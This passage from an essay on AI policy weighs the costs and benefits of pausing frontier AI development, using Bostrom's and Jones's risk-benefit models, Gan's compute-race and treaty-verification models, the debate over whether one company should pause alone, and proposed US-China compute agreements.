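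which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be about 33 percent.

The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q₀* · *m₁*) / (*q₁* · *m₀*)

where *m₀* and *m₁* are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good as well as longer, the 33 percent threshold would rise to 67 percent.

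The 97 percent figure comes from averaging over a near-certainty of immediate death and a small chance of a very long life. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the formula would justify killing 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, which hardly anyone would accept. He also points out that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and some of his later models give less weight to each additional year of life.

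The formula also compares launching now with never launching. Most advocates of a pause want to launch later, when it is safer.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model therefore lets safety research reduce the risk by a constant proportion each year. While researchers work, 2.5 percent of people die annually (1/40) and miss the benefits. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the current risk is above

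(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk, roughly the proportion removed each year when progress is slow. The table gives this threshold and some of the waiting times that Bostrom reports. The last column discounts the future at 3 percent a year, which means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait from 50% with discounting |
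|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The waits are longest when progress is neither very slow nor very fast, as explained earlier. Discounting usually lengthens them, because distant centuries of extra life lose most of their value while dying soon remains almost as bad. By Bostrom's formulas, a 3 percent discount rate lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching from 97 percent to about 44 percent. But discounting shortens the waits if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Even then, with 3 percent discounting and risk falling by 10 percent a year, launching immediately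 is never best if the risk is above 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards.

The model's short waits are probably too short because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. About 63 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.8 percent, because most people are still far from old age. If we put 0.8 percent into the formula with a 10 percent yearly fall in risk, the launch threshold drops from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The wait from a 20 percent risk is then about 11 years instead of 8 months, or somewhat less after allowing for today's population getting older. Changing this one assumption therefore strengthens the case for a pause.

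In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study it directly. On that assumption, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then wait for months or a few years before using the system widely. He also considers how ordinary research on ageing, done without superintelligence, could make a long pause much less deadly. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would cause fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would now.

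### The deaths during a ten-year pause

A simpler calculation avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would save 82 million lives on average. Over the same decade, about 630 million people will die of ordinary causes.

Even a very good AI would not prevent all those deaths. If earlier AI did prevent them all, the pause would lead to almost eight times as many deaths as it prevented. The pause would cause more deaths than it prevented only if earlier AI would have prevented more than 82/630, or about 13 percent, of those deaths.

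In the units used for *d*, 630 million deaths are 7.7 percent of the population, so a ten-year pause causes deaths equal to at most 7.7 percentage points, and a one-year pause at most about 0.8. A pause therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk by more than 0.8 points for each year it lasts, even if AI would have prevented every death. For someone who starts at 10 percent, Gan's assumptions about safety research imply that a one-year pause lowers the risk by about 6 points, well above this threshold. The ten-year pause in the example lowers it by only 0.1 points a year, so its value depends heavily on what AI would do for medicine.

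Counting deaths gives the same weight to an 85-year-old saved from pneumonia and a child killed in an AI catastrophe. Suppose each person AI saved would gain 10 years, while each person it killed would lose 40. A pause would then lose more years of life than it saves only if AI would have prevented more than 52 percent of the deaths. If AI would give everyone centuries of life, the break-even point returns to 13 percent, because extinction would take those centuries from everyone too.

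Bostrom expects that even AI close to superintelligence would not reduce death rates quickly, since many treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients around the world. This supports a pause less than it seems to, because a pause would still delay the benefits. If they would otherwise take 15 years to arrive, a ten-year pause would put them off until year 25, and people would die in the years between. A slow rollout mostly means that the harm from a pause would come later, although some people now alive would die before the treatments arrived with or without a pause.

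A better reason to doubt large gains is that new treatments may not reach many of the people who need them. Tuberculosis has been curable for decades and still kills more than a million people a year, mainly because patients don't get diagnosed or treated in time. A superintelligence that could reverse ageing cheaply would save far more than 13 percent of people, but a model moderately stronger than today's might not, especially if researchers could use today's models throughout the pause.

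### Who would bear the cost

A pause would benefit some people and harm others. A 25-year-old American man has roughly a 4 percent chance of dying before he is 45, so he can wait for safer AI at little risk. Most 85-year-olds would die before a ten-year pause ended. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, it should on balance favour shorter delays.

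One reply is that a person who has lived 70 good years has already had a full life, so policy should protect the young first. Bostrom thinks this confuses age with the poor health that usually comes with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out that patients agree to their operations, and Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A pause raises a similar problem, because it would make dying people wait whether or not they agreed. But a launch that goes wrong kills people who wanted no part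 in it and can't be reversed, while a pause leaves most people alive to change their minds.

Häggström also argues that people care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it is plausible that many people want the world to continue after them and would give up some years of their own lives for it.

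Bostrom thinks people's wishes for their families roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers. This seems right for living relatives. But people who hope to have grandchildren one day, or who want humanity to survive, have a reason for caution that nothing in the model offsets.

The biggest omission is future generations. If future lives count equally and extinction would prevent at least 55 billion of them, the ten-year pause in the example is worthwhile even if AI would have prevented every death. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people will be born in a little over four centuries. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, reducing the risk of extinction can justify even very long delays to technology.

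Even on the impersonal view, waiting is only worthwhile up to a point, because something else could wipe out humanity in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI risk against these background dangers. If they carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research lowers AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

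Bostrom says that his paper covers only part of the question, because it considers only people who already exist. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but left it for later work that "might never get done". He also says that his results do not support any particular policy on their own, partly because nobody controls the timing of superintelligence and a badly run pause could backfire. Häggström dreads the thought of policymakers reading the paper. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for speed without defending it as advice.

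Häggström is right that people can repeat a striking figure such as 97 percent without mentioning the assumptions behind it. But the person-affecting view is legitimate, because many people care mostly about themselves and those they know, and governments spend much more on current citizens than on distant generations. Anyone who proposes a long pause should be able to say what people who are ill now would lose.

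### Growth and the value of extra money

Economists usually begin with income, since AI could make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for that growth in income.

The answer depends mainly on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a limit however much the person spends.

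In Jones's simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Continuing with AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption (around $250,000 compared with about $40,000). When γ is 1, people have to become 55 times richer before this figure reaches ten, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the threshold falls to five, which is below the current figure of six, so they should stop immediately, whatever γ is.

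In Jones's other model, the risk occurs only once, at the start. Without AI, incomes in this model grow by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. The next table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| What successful AI would do | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise growth to 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Make everyone infinitely rich at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
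| Raise growth to 10% a year and halve the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk when γ is 2. On Jones's figures, a year of life in the United States today is worth 6 units of well-being and a year with unlimited money is worth 7, and few people would take much risk of losing 6 to gain 1. The benefit of living longer has no such limit, and a lower death rate directly offsets the added chance of dying from AI. The economic case for accepting a high risk therefore rests mostly on medicine, as Bostrom's does.

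Giving more weight to the distant future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. That high figure depends partly on assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and lives twice as long, the limit is 50 percent.

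Jones accepts that the models leave out the possibility of delaying AI until it is safer. They also treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, though many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's paper to include pauses that improve safety. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was best in certain cases where the original results had favored not pausing.

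The next table uses the models to show how far a one-year delay would have to lower a 2 percent risk of extinction to be worthwhile.

| What counts, and what AI would do | Cost of one year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Existing people live 1,400 more years, with Bostrom's 2.5% death rate until launch | 2.4 |
| Existing people live 60 more years instead of 40, with the same death rate | 0.8 |
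| AI prevents every ordinary death, at the actual death rate | 0.8 |
| AI prevents 13% of ordinary deaths | 0.1 |
| Growth rises to 10%, γ = 1 | 0.7 |
| Growth rises to 10%, γ = 2 | 0.2 |
| Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves, γ = 2 | 0.6 |
| Future generations count equally, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.1 |

In every row except the first, which uses a death rate about three times too high, the loss from a year of delay is less than one percentage point. For a pause of a few months, *d* is therefore small on any of these views, and whether the pause is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whether it reduces the risk. Over ten years, the loss could reach several points, so someone who thinks the total risk is only 2 percent could reasonably reject the pause even if it would eliminate that risk. The loss from a permanent pause would be much larger,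 because people would never get the benefits.

### Lost services and the price of safety

Customers would also lose AI services if companies moved computing power into safety research. Under Gan's policy of learning first and developing later, they would get no services for the first 30 months but would lose only 13 percent of the value of five years of services. The loss is that small because computing power and model quality grow so fast that most of the value comes in the later years.

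If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a lab could choose a policy with smaller losses for customers. It would spend seven and a half months on safety before resuming development, and customers would lose 4.1 percent over five years. The remaining chance of catastrophe would then be 8 percent, compared with 2 percent under the policy with larger losses. Customers would lose less at first under other kinds of pause. For example, if a lab stopped all its research and used the computing power to run existing models, customers would get more service for a while.

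Gan reports the lost services and the risk separately, without converting one into the other. The 13 percent loss also does not account for the chance that a catastrophe leaves nobody to serve. That chance is 75 percent at full speed in Gan's scenario, so customers could expect only a little over a quarter of the full-speed value. With the delay, they would have at least a 92 percent chance of receiving 87 percent of that value, or about 80 percent on average. On those assumptions, even a person who cared only about AI services should prefer the delay. The advantage is smaller for anyone who assumes a lower risk at full speed, and it disappears when that risk is small.

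US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

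By the same arithmetic, a pause that lowered the risk by one percentage point would be worth up to about 12 percent of American GDP a year for ten years. This is a limit on the economic cost alone, because it leaves out any lives that earlier AI would have saved. Poorer countries put a lower monetary value on reducing risks to life and might not want to pay as much.

Jones's model covers spending on safety while development continues. In its main case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 percent. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. Even with such weak returns, and with no value placed on future generations, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. It rises to 29.5 percent if future people equal in number to today's population also count.

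Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations. But in a third, the best level was zero, because the risk was tiny or the money would hardly have reduced it.

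## Whether a pause could be carried out and kept

Many people who reject a pause say only that it is unrealistic. In terms of the earlier calculation, they think *q*, the chance that a pause works, is too low. But "unrealistic" can mean several things, and some count against a pause much more than others.

In a 2012 account of political feasibility, the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule a policy out, while soft constraints, such as a weak economy or a hostile public, only make it less likely to succeed if people try it. A policy that nobody is trying can therefore still be feasible, just as someone who never goes running may be able to run a mile.

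Most versions of a pause are physically possible, since companies can leave their chips idle. Even a long global pause may be technically possible. A working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday concluded that a pause of at least a decade would be feasible, assuming that world leaders would want to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating soon enough (Weinberg 2026, *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*). Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models, and governments would gradually replace the existing ones with chips useful only for running approved models.

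The claim that governments would not adopt a pause now is about soft constraints. It is probably true, and the working group's report does not refute it, because the group assumed willing leaders. But leaders and their opinions can change. A low chance of adoption is a reason to expect a campaign for a pause to fail, but it does not show that the campaign would do harm.

The most damaging claim is that governments would adopt a pause but carry it out badly, which would raise the chance of incurring *b*, the risk added by a pause that fails.

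The earlier invented figures show why the difference matters. A pause that works removes 4 points of risk, one that fails adds 2, and the delay does harm equal to 0.5 points. Suppose a campaign has a 10 percent chance of getting a treaty signed, and a signed treaty has a 60 percent chance of working. The overall chance of success is only 6 percent, far below the 42 percent that a pause needed earlier to beat doing nothing. But 90 percent of the time no treaty is signed, so there is no harm or delay. If governments do sign, the expected net gain is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 − 0.5, or 1.1 points, so the campaign's expected net gain is a tenth of that, about 0.11 points. If a signed treaty had only a 30 percent chance of working, signing it would produce an expected net loss of 0.7 points, and the campaign would be harmful on average however small its chance of getting the treaty signed.

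### Backing the best policy or the likely one

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theory of the second best. It holds that if one condition for the ideal outcome can't be met, meeting all the others may be worse than giving up some of them too. A standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. Breaking it up would normally help customers by lowering prices and increasing production, but if nobody can limit the pollution, the harm from the extra production may outweigh the benefit of lower prices.

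An ideal pause would cover every country, as well as chips and algorithms. A government that can restrain only its own companies could raise the risk of catastrophe by doing its share of that plan. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical example that again assumes a 75 percent risk for a single country. When two countries race at full speed, the global chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. It rises to 97 percent if the leading country caps the monthly risk from its own development. The cap slows the leader late in the process, when models are most dangerous, which lets an unrestrained rival catch up with equally dangerous models.

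A different domestic rule does much better. If the leader devotes 5 percent of its compute to making models stronger and 25 percent to safety throughout, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 41 percent. The second-best policy in this model is still a slowdown, though not the one a country with no rivals would choose.

Philosophers argue about a similar problem on a smaller scale. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a new book, but if he accepts, he will never write the review. Some conclude that he should decline. Others reply that he can't use his own laziness as an excuse for declining, since he could write the review if he chose to.

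Each answer seems right for different people in the AI debate. A campaigner has no control over how officials will enforce a pause, and should take their likely failings as given. A president who could enforce it properly has no such excuse, and neither does the head of an AI company who says that a pause is hopeless because companies won't stop.

### One company stopping alone

A company can stop its own training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in 2026. But a company can't control how its competitors respond.

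Mowshowitz (2026) makes the moral case for stopping anyway in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, arguing that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, ideally while telling everyone else to stop, unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. The strategic case is that each advance at the frontier leaves society less time to prepare, and that people who give up well-paid jobs over a danger are more convincing than people who warn about it while adding to it.

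The blogger Scott Alexander attacked this position in autumn 2026 in an essay called *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). As he defines it, SURA requires safety-minded companies to stop, their employees to quit and safety-minded countries to restrict AI, whether or not their rivals carry on. He objects that its supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it will probably not happen. He thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C, which covers everything else. Under Plan C, the most careful companies try to stay ahead and make their models safe before less careful ones catch up, which they cannot do if they have already closed. Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point, though he thinks reasonable forms of SURA would probably help Plan C too.

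Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes the economic version of Alexander's argument. Extra monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up, and tighter competition would push them all towards riskier strategies. Decker also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. If that is right, a company that lost a few months now would have time to recover them. Decker's post carries an advertisement for Mechanize, though he says his views are independent of it.

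A rough calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to reach dangerous AI first, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful one wins and 30 percent if the careless one does. The overall risk is 20 percent. If the careful company quits for good, the risk rises to 30 percent, unless its exit causes a general pause, which would lower the risk to 5 percent. Quitting therefore reduces the overall risk only if it has more than a 40 percent chance of causing a general pause. If the careless company would also slow down without a competitor to chase or copy, so that its risk fell to 25 percent, the threshold would drop to 25 percent, which is still a high chance to expect from one company's exit.

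A temporary stop needs much less. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. If such a pause cut the careful company's chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent, the risk would rise by 1 point if nobody followed. A 6 or 7 percent chance of starting a general pause would be enough to justify the company's pause.

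Irving points out a difficulty with his own plan. A company that promises a conditional pause has to judge whether its rivals have really responded, and the evidence will be ambiguous. Companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence, so he doubts that a conditional pause is always easier to get than an unconditional one.

The value of the lead is also uncertain. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do alignment research, but that this lead will probably be less than a month. A three-month pause would erase a lead that short, but the lead would not have allowed much safety work anyway, so Plan C would lose less from a pause than Alexander fears.

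Alexander later defended his view with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. He hates war, but would not tell Ukraine to surrender. Pace replies with an analogy about a group of Mexican citizens who learn that drug cartels plan to overthrow the government, and raise their own militia to overthrow it first. Most people would want the government to arrest both the cartels and the militia.

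Pace's analogy seems closer for loss of control, because a nuclear arsenal can protect its owner without being used, while a misaligned superintelligence threatens whoever builds it. Alexander's is closer for misuse, where it matters a great deal who has the technology. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) raises a different worry, that Plan C amounts in practice to the nationalist plan Alexander would dislike, since both call for "the good guys" to build dangerous AI before the bad guys do. Every competitor can reason the same way, which is one way a race starts.

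The dispute is narrower than the essays' titles suggest. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. Irving wants one company to pause first and see whether the others join.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

The usual argument that rival countries won't pause comes from a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two governments would rather pause together than race together. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing lets it win if the other pauses and keeps it from losing if the other races. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had paused.

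Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that this is only one possible game. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad losing control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

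A simplified version shows the main result. Suppose the two rivals are equal, a state that races alone always wins, and winning safely is worth 1 and losing 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later. The table shows a state's expected payoff when a catastrophe is worth −1 and when it is worth −4.

| What happens | Catastrophe costs 1 | Catastrophe costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| This state races alone | 0.70 | 0.25 |
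| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| The rival races alone | −0.15 | −0.60 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too, because the gain from winning for certain is smaller than the expected harm from losing control. This holds when a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. If the loser still got 30% of the value of winning, the threshold would fall to about 1.3. A government can therefore make a pause more attractive to its rival by promising to share the benefits of winning.

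Even in the second column, a state that expects its rival to race should race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, because both sides want a mutual pause but each fears that the other will cheat. They also describe three others. In Preemption, which is most likely when the rivals are nearly level, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe looks so harmful that each would pause even if the other did not.

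The result depends heavily on the 15 percent risk. In the simplified game, the switch comes only when a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good if the risk is 5 percent, and 49 times as bad if the risk is 1 percent. Extinction might well be that bad, but leaders who privately think the danger is remote will still race.

Roussel and colleagues accept that room for a moratorium currently seems limited, but they think it is growing as people take the danger more seriously. Most of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls. For example, 43 percent of respondents in a 2023 YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But their model depends on what governments believe, which polls show only indirectly. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a prohibition.

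### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government's response to Amodei's September essay was encouraging. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). This corresponds to the worst case for a pause in the model, a race in which the winner takes everything and catastrophe carries little weight.

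The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together on AI. State media were harsher. But Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Beijing could easily reject an offer to slow down together that came with a plan to keep China behind, so its answer is weak evidence of how it would respond to a more equal proposal.

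Other Chinese statements are more favorable to some kind of agreement, though none is an offer to stop training. Castillo and Chan note that President Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and that the head of the Ministry of State Security wants faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. The two presidents were expected to discuss AI governance at a meeting planned for 24 September.

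### How long an agreement could last

If the United States and China agreed to pause, each would worry that the other had secretly resumed. Gan asks how much time a country would have to respond to such a breakout, and whether that would be enough to deter one.

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's discoveries, which at first supply 81 percent of its progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to pick up, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. This may be why Scher and colleagues expect a US pause to gain only half as much time as the AI Futures Project does. Gan takes the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project, and 81 percent is just the value that makes those two figures consistent.

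The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one resumes development while the other stays paused, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors discover this in time, the second country also resumes development, and both get 1.

A country that cheats then gets 1 if inspectors find the breakout in time and 3.2 if they don't. Keeping the agreement gives it 2.5, so cheating is no better once the chance of being found in time reaches about 32 percent, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. The less time inspectors have, the more intensive and expensive the inspections need to be. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspections. At the cost Gan assumes, that is enough only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months.

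A secret project started at the beginning of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. Neither country's best model improves during the pause, but computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a project that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap sooner. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. At month 18.9 it drops below 6.9 months, and from then on the burden of adequate inspections would outweigh the value of the pause to either side.

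Changing the example's assumptions moves that date a great deal.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months after a breakout is discovered | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
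| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps because it makes keeping the agreement safer, and so more valuable, without increasing the reward for a breakout. Gan assumes that it lowers the risk during cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. The last row is discouraging for an agreement between near equals, because a follower that close behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. That agreement could still start if inspection cost half as much.

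The values in this game are assumptions. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the most important ones and warns that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. If the values are wrong, a pause should still get harder to police as chips accumulate, even without better models.

Some of the assumptions overstate how well the agreement would hold. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a breakout still succeeds about two times in three. To cut this to one in ten, a government would have to pay 5.2 for inspections at the start, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

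However, the game may overstate the follower's reason to cheat, because it treats a breakout as a victory once the follower passes the leader's halted AI. In Gan's model, a follower that broke out at the start of a three-year pause would lead only temporarily. The leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, even if it waited until the end of the pause to restart. If only that final goal matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

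A greater danger can make an agreement harder to keep. The game assumes a 40 percent risk of catastrophe when both countries race. If the risk is instead 80 percent, as in Gan's main scenario, racing is so dangerous that the leader would stay paused even after discovering a breakout. Its threat to restart is then empty, and the follower can cheat freely. Six months of safety research make the threat believable again, but the agreement can then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

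The obvious remedy is to stop chips from accumulating. The AI Futures Project has proposed a US–Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040. That is longer than any period in the table, so the pause would need either much cheaper inspections or a way to limit compute. A hardwired pause might even make the agreement easier to police over time, because a secret project would have fewer useful chips each year.

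### What inspectors would have to check

In the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible. Scher and colleagues do not think a pact between those two alone would be enough, because they expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years.

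The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the agreement would prohibit training even that model again.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Running at a realistic speed, that many chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore break the monitoring rule without much trouble but would struggle to train a frontier model.

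Governments would have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would at first need physical access to data centres to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

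The most controversial part of the plan is a ban on some research. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a long halt requires it. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The ban looks like the weakest part of the plan, because an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and it is weaker still if AI systems can do the research themselves.

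If a country refuses to join or breaks the rules, the draft provides for export controls, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt a dangerous project. It lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI, but this means a country that cheated could develop prohibited AI sooner. If countries dismantled their chips and factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

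Inspections could also expose military and commercial secrets. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, but cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

Researchers disagree about what inspectors should try to verify first. Inspectors could confirm that chips are running only approved models, for instance by repeating a sample of the calculations. This suits a complete halt to training, but Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on it too heavily. Inspectors could instead check that each training run stays within agreed limits. This is probably harder, but it would let some training continue, so pacing needs something like it.

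Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log how they use all their computing power and publish audited totals. They admit that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. That may be good enough for pacing. It would be less reassuring in a full pause if a company could secretly use that 6 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, where a quarter of the compute gives half the speed, the company could still advance at about a third of its normal pace.

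Nobody has a reliable figure for *q*, but its two parts, adoption and compliance, seem to have very different odds for a treaty. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to adopt one soon, judging by what they said in September. If they did adopt one and meant it, they seem to have a reasonable chance of keeping it for a year or so. Keeping it for a decade would be much harder unless they also controlled chips and research.

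Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a full agreement is missing, and they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. This staged approach has some appeal even for people who oppose a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the AI company employees who signed the July statement do not want a pause. But work on the pacing tools the signers asked for could begin without any country giving up its lead.

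## How a pause compares with other remedies

Even if governments could maintain a pause and it made people safer, it would still be a mistake if another remedy did more good. A pause should be compared only with measures that governments or companies might realistically adopt, and each should be judged by its probable results.

The economist Harold Demsetz made this point in 1969 against colleagues who compared real, imperfect markets with an ideal arrangement that nobody knew how to create. He called this the "nirvana" approach and wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another.

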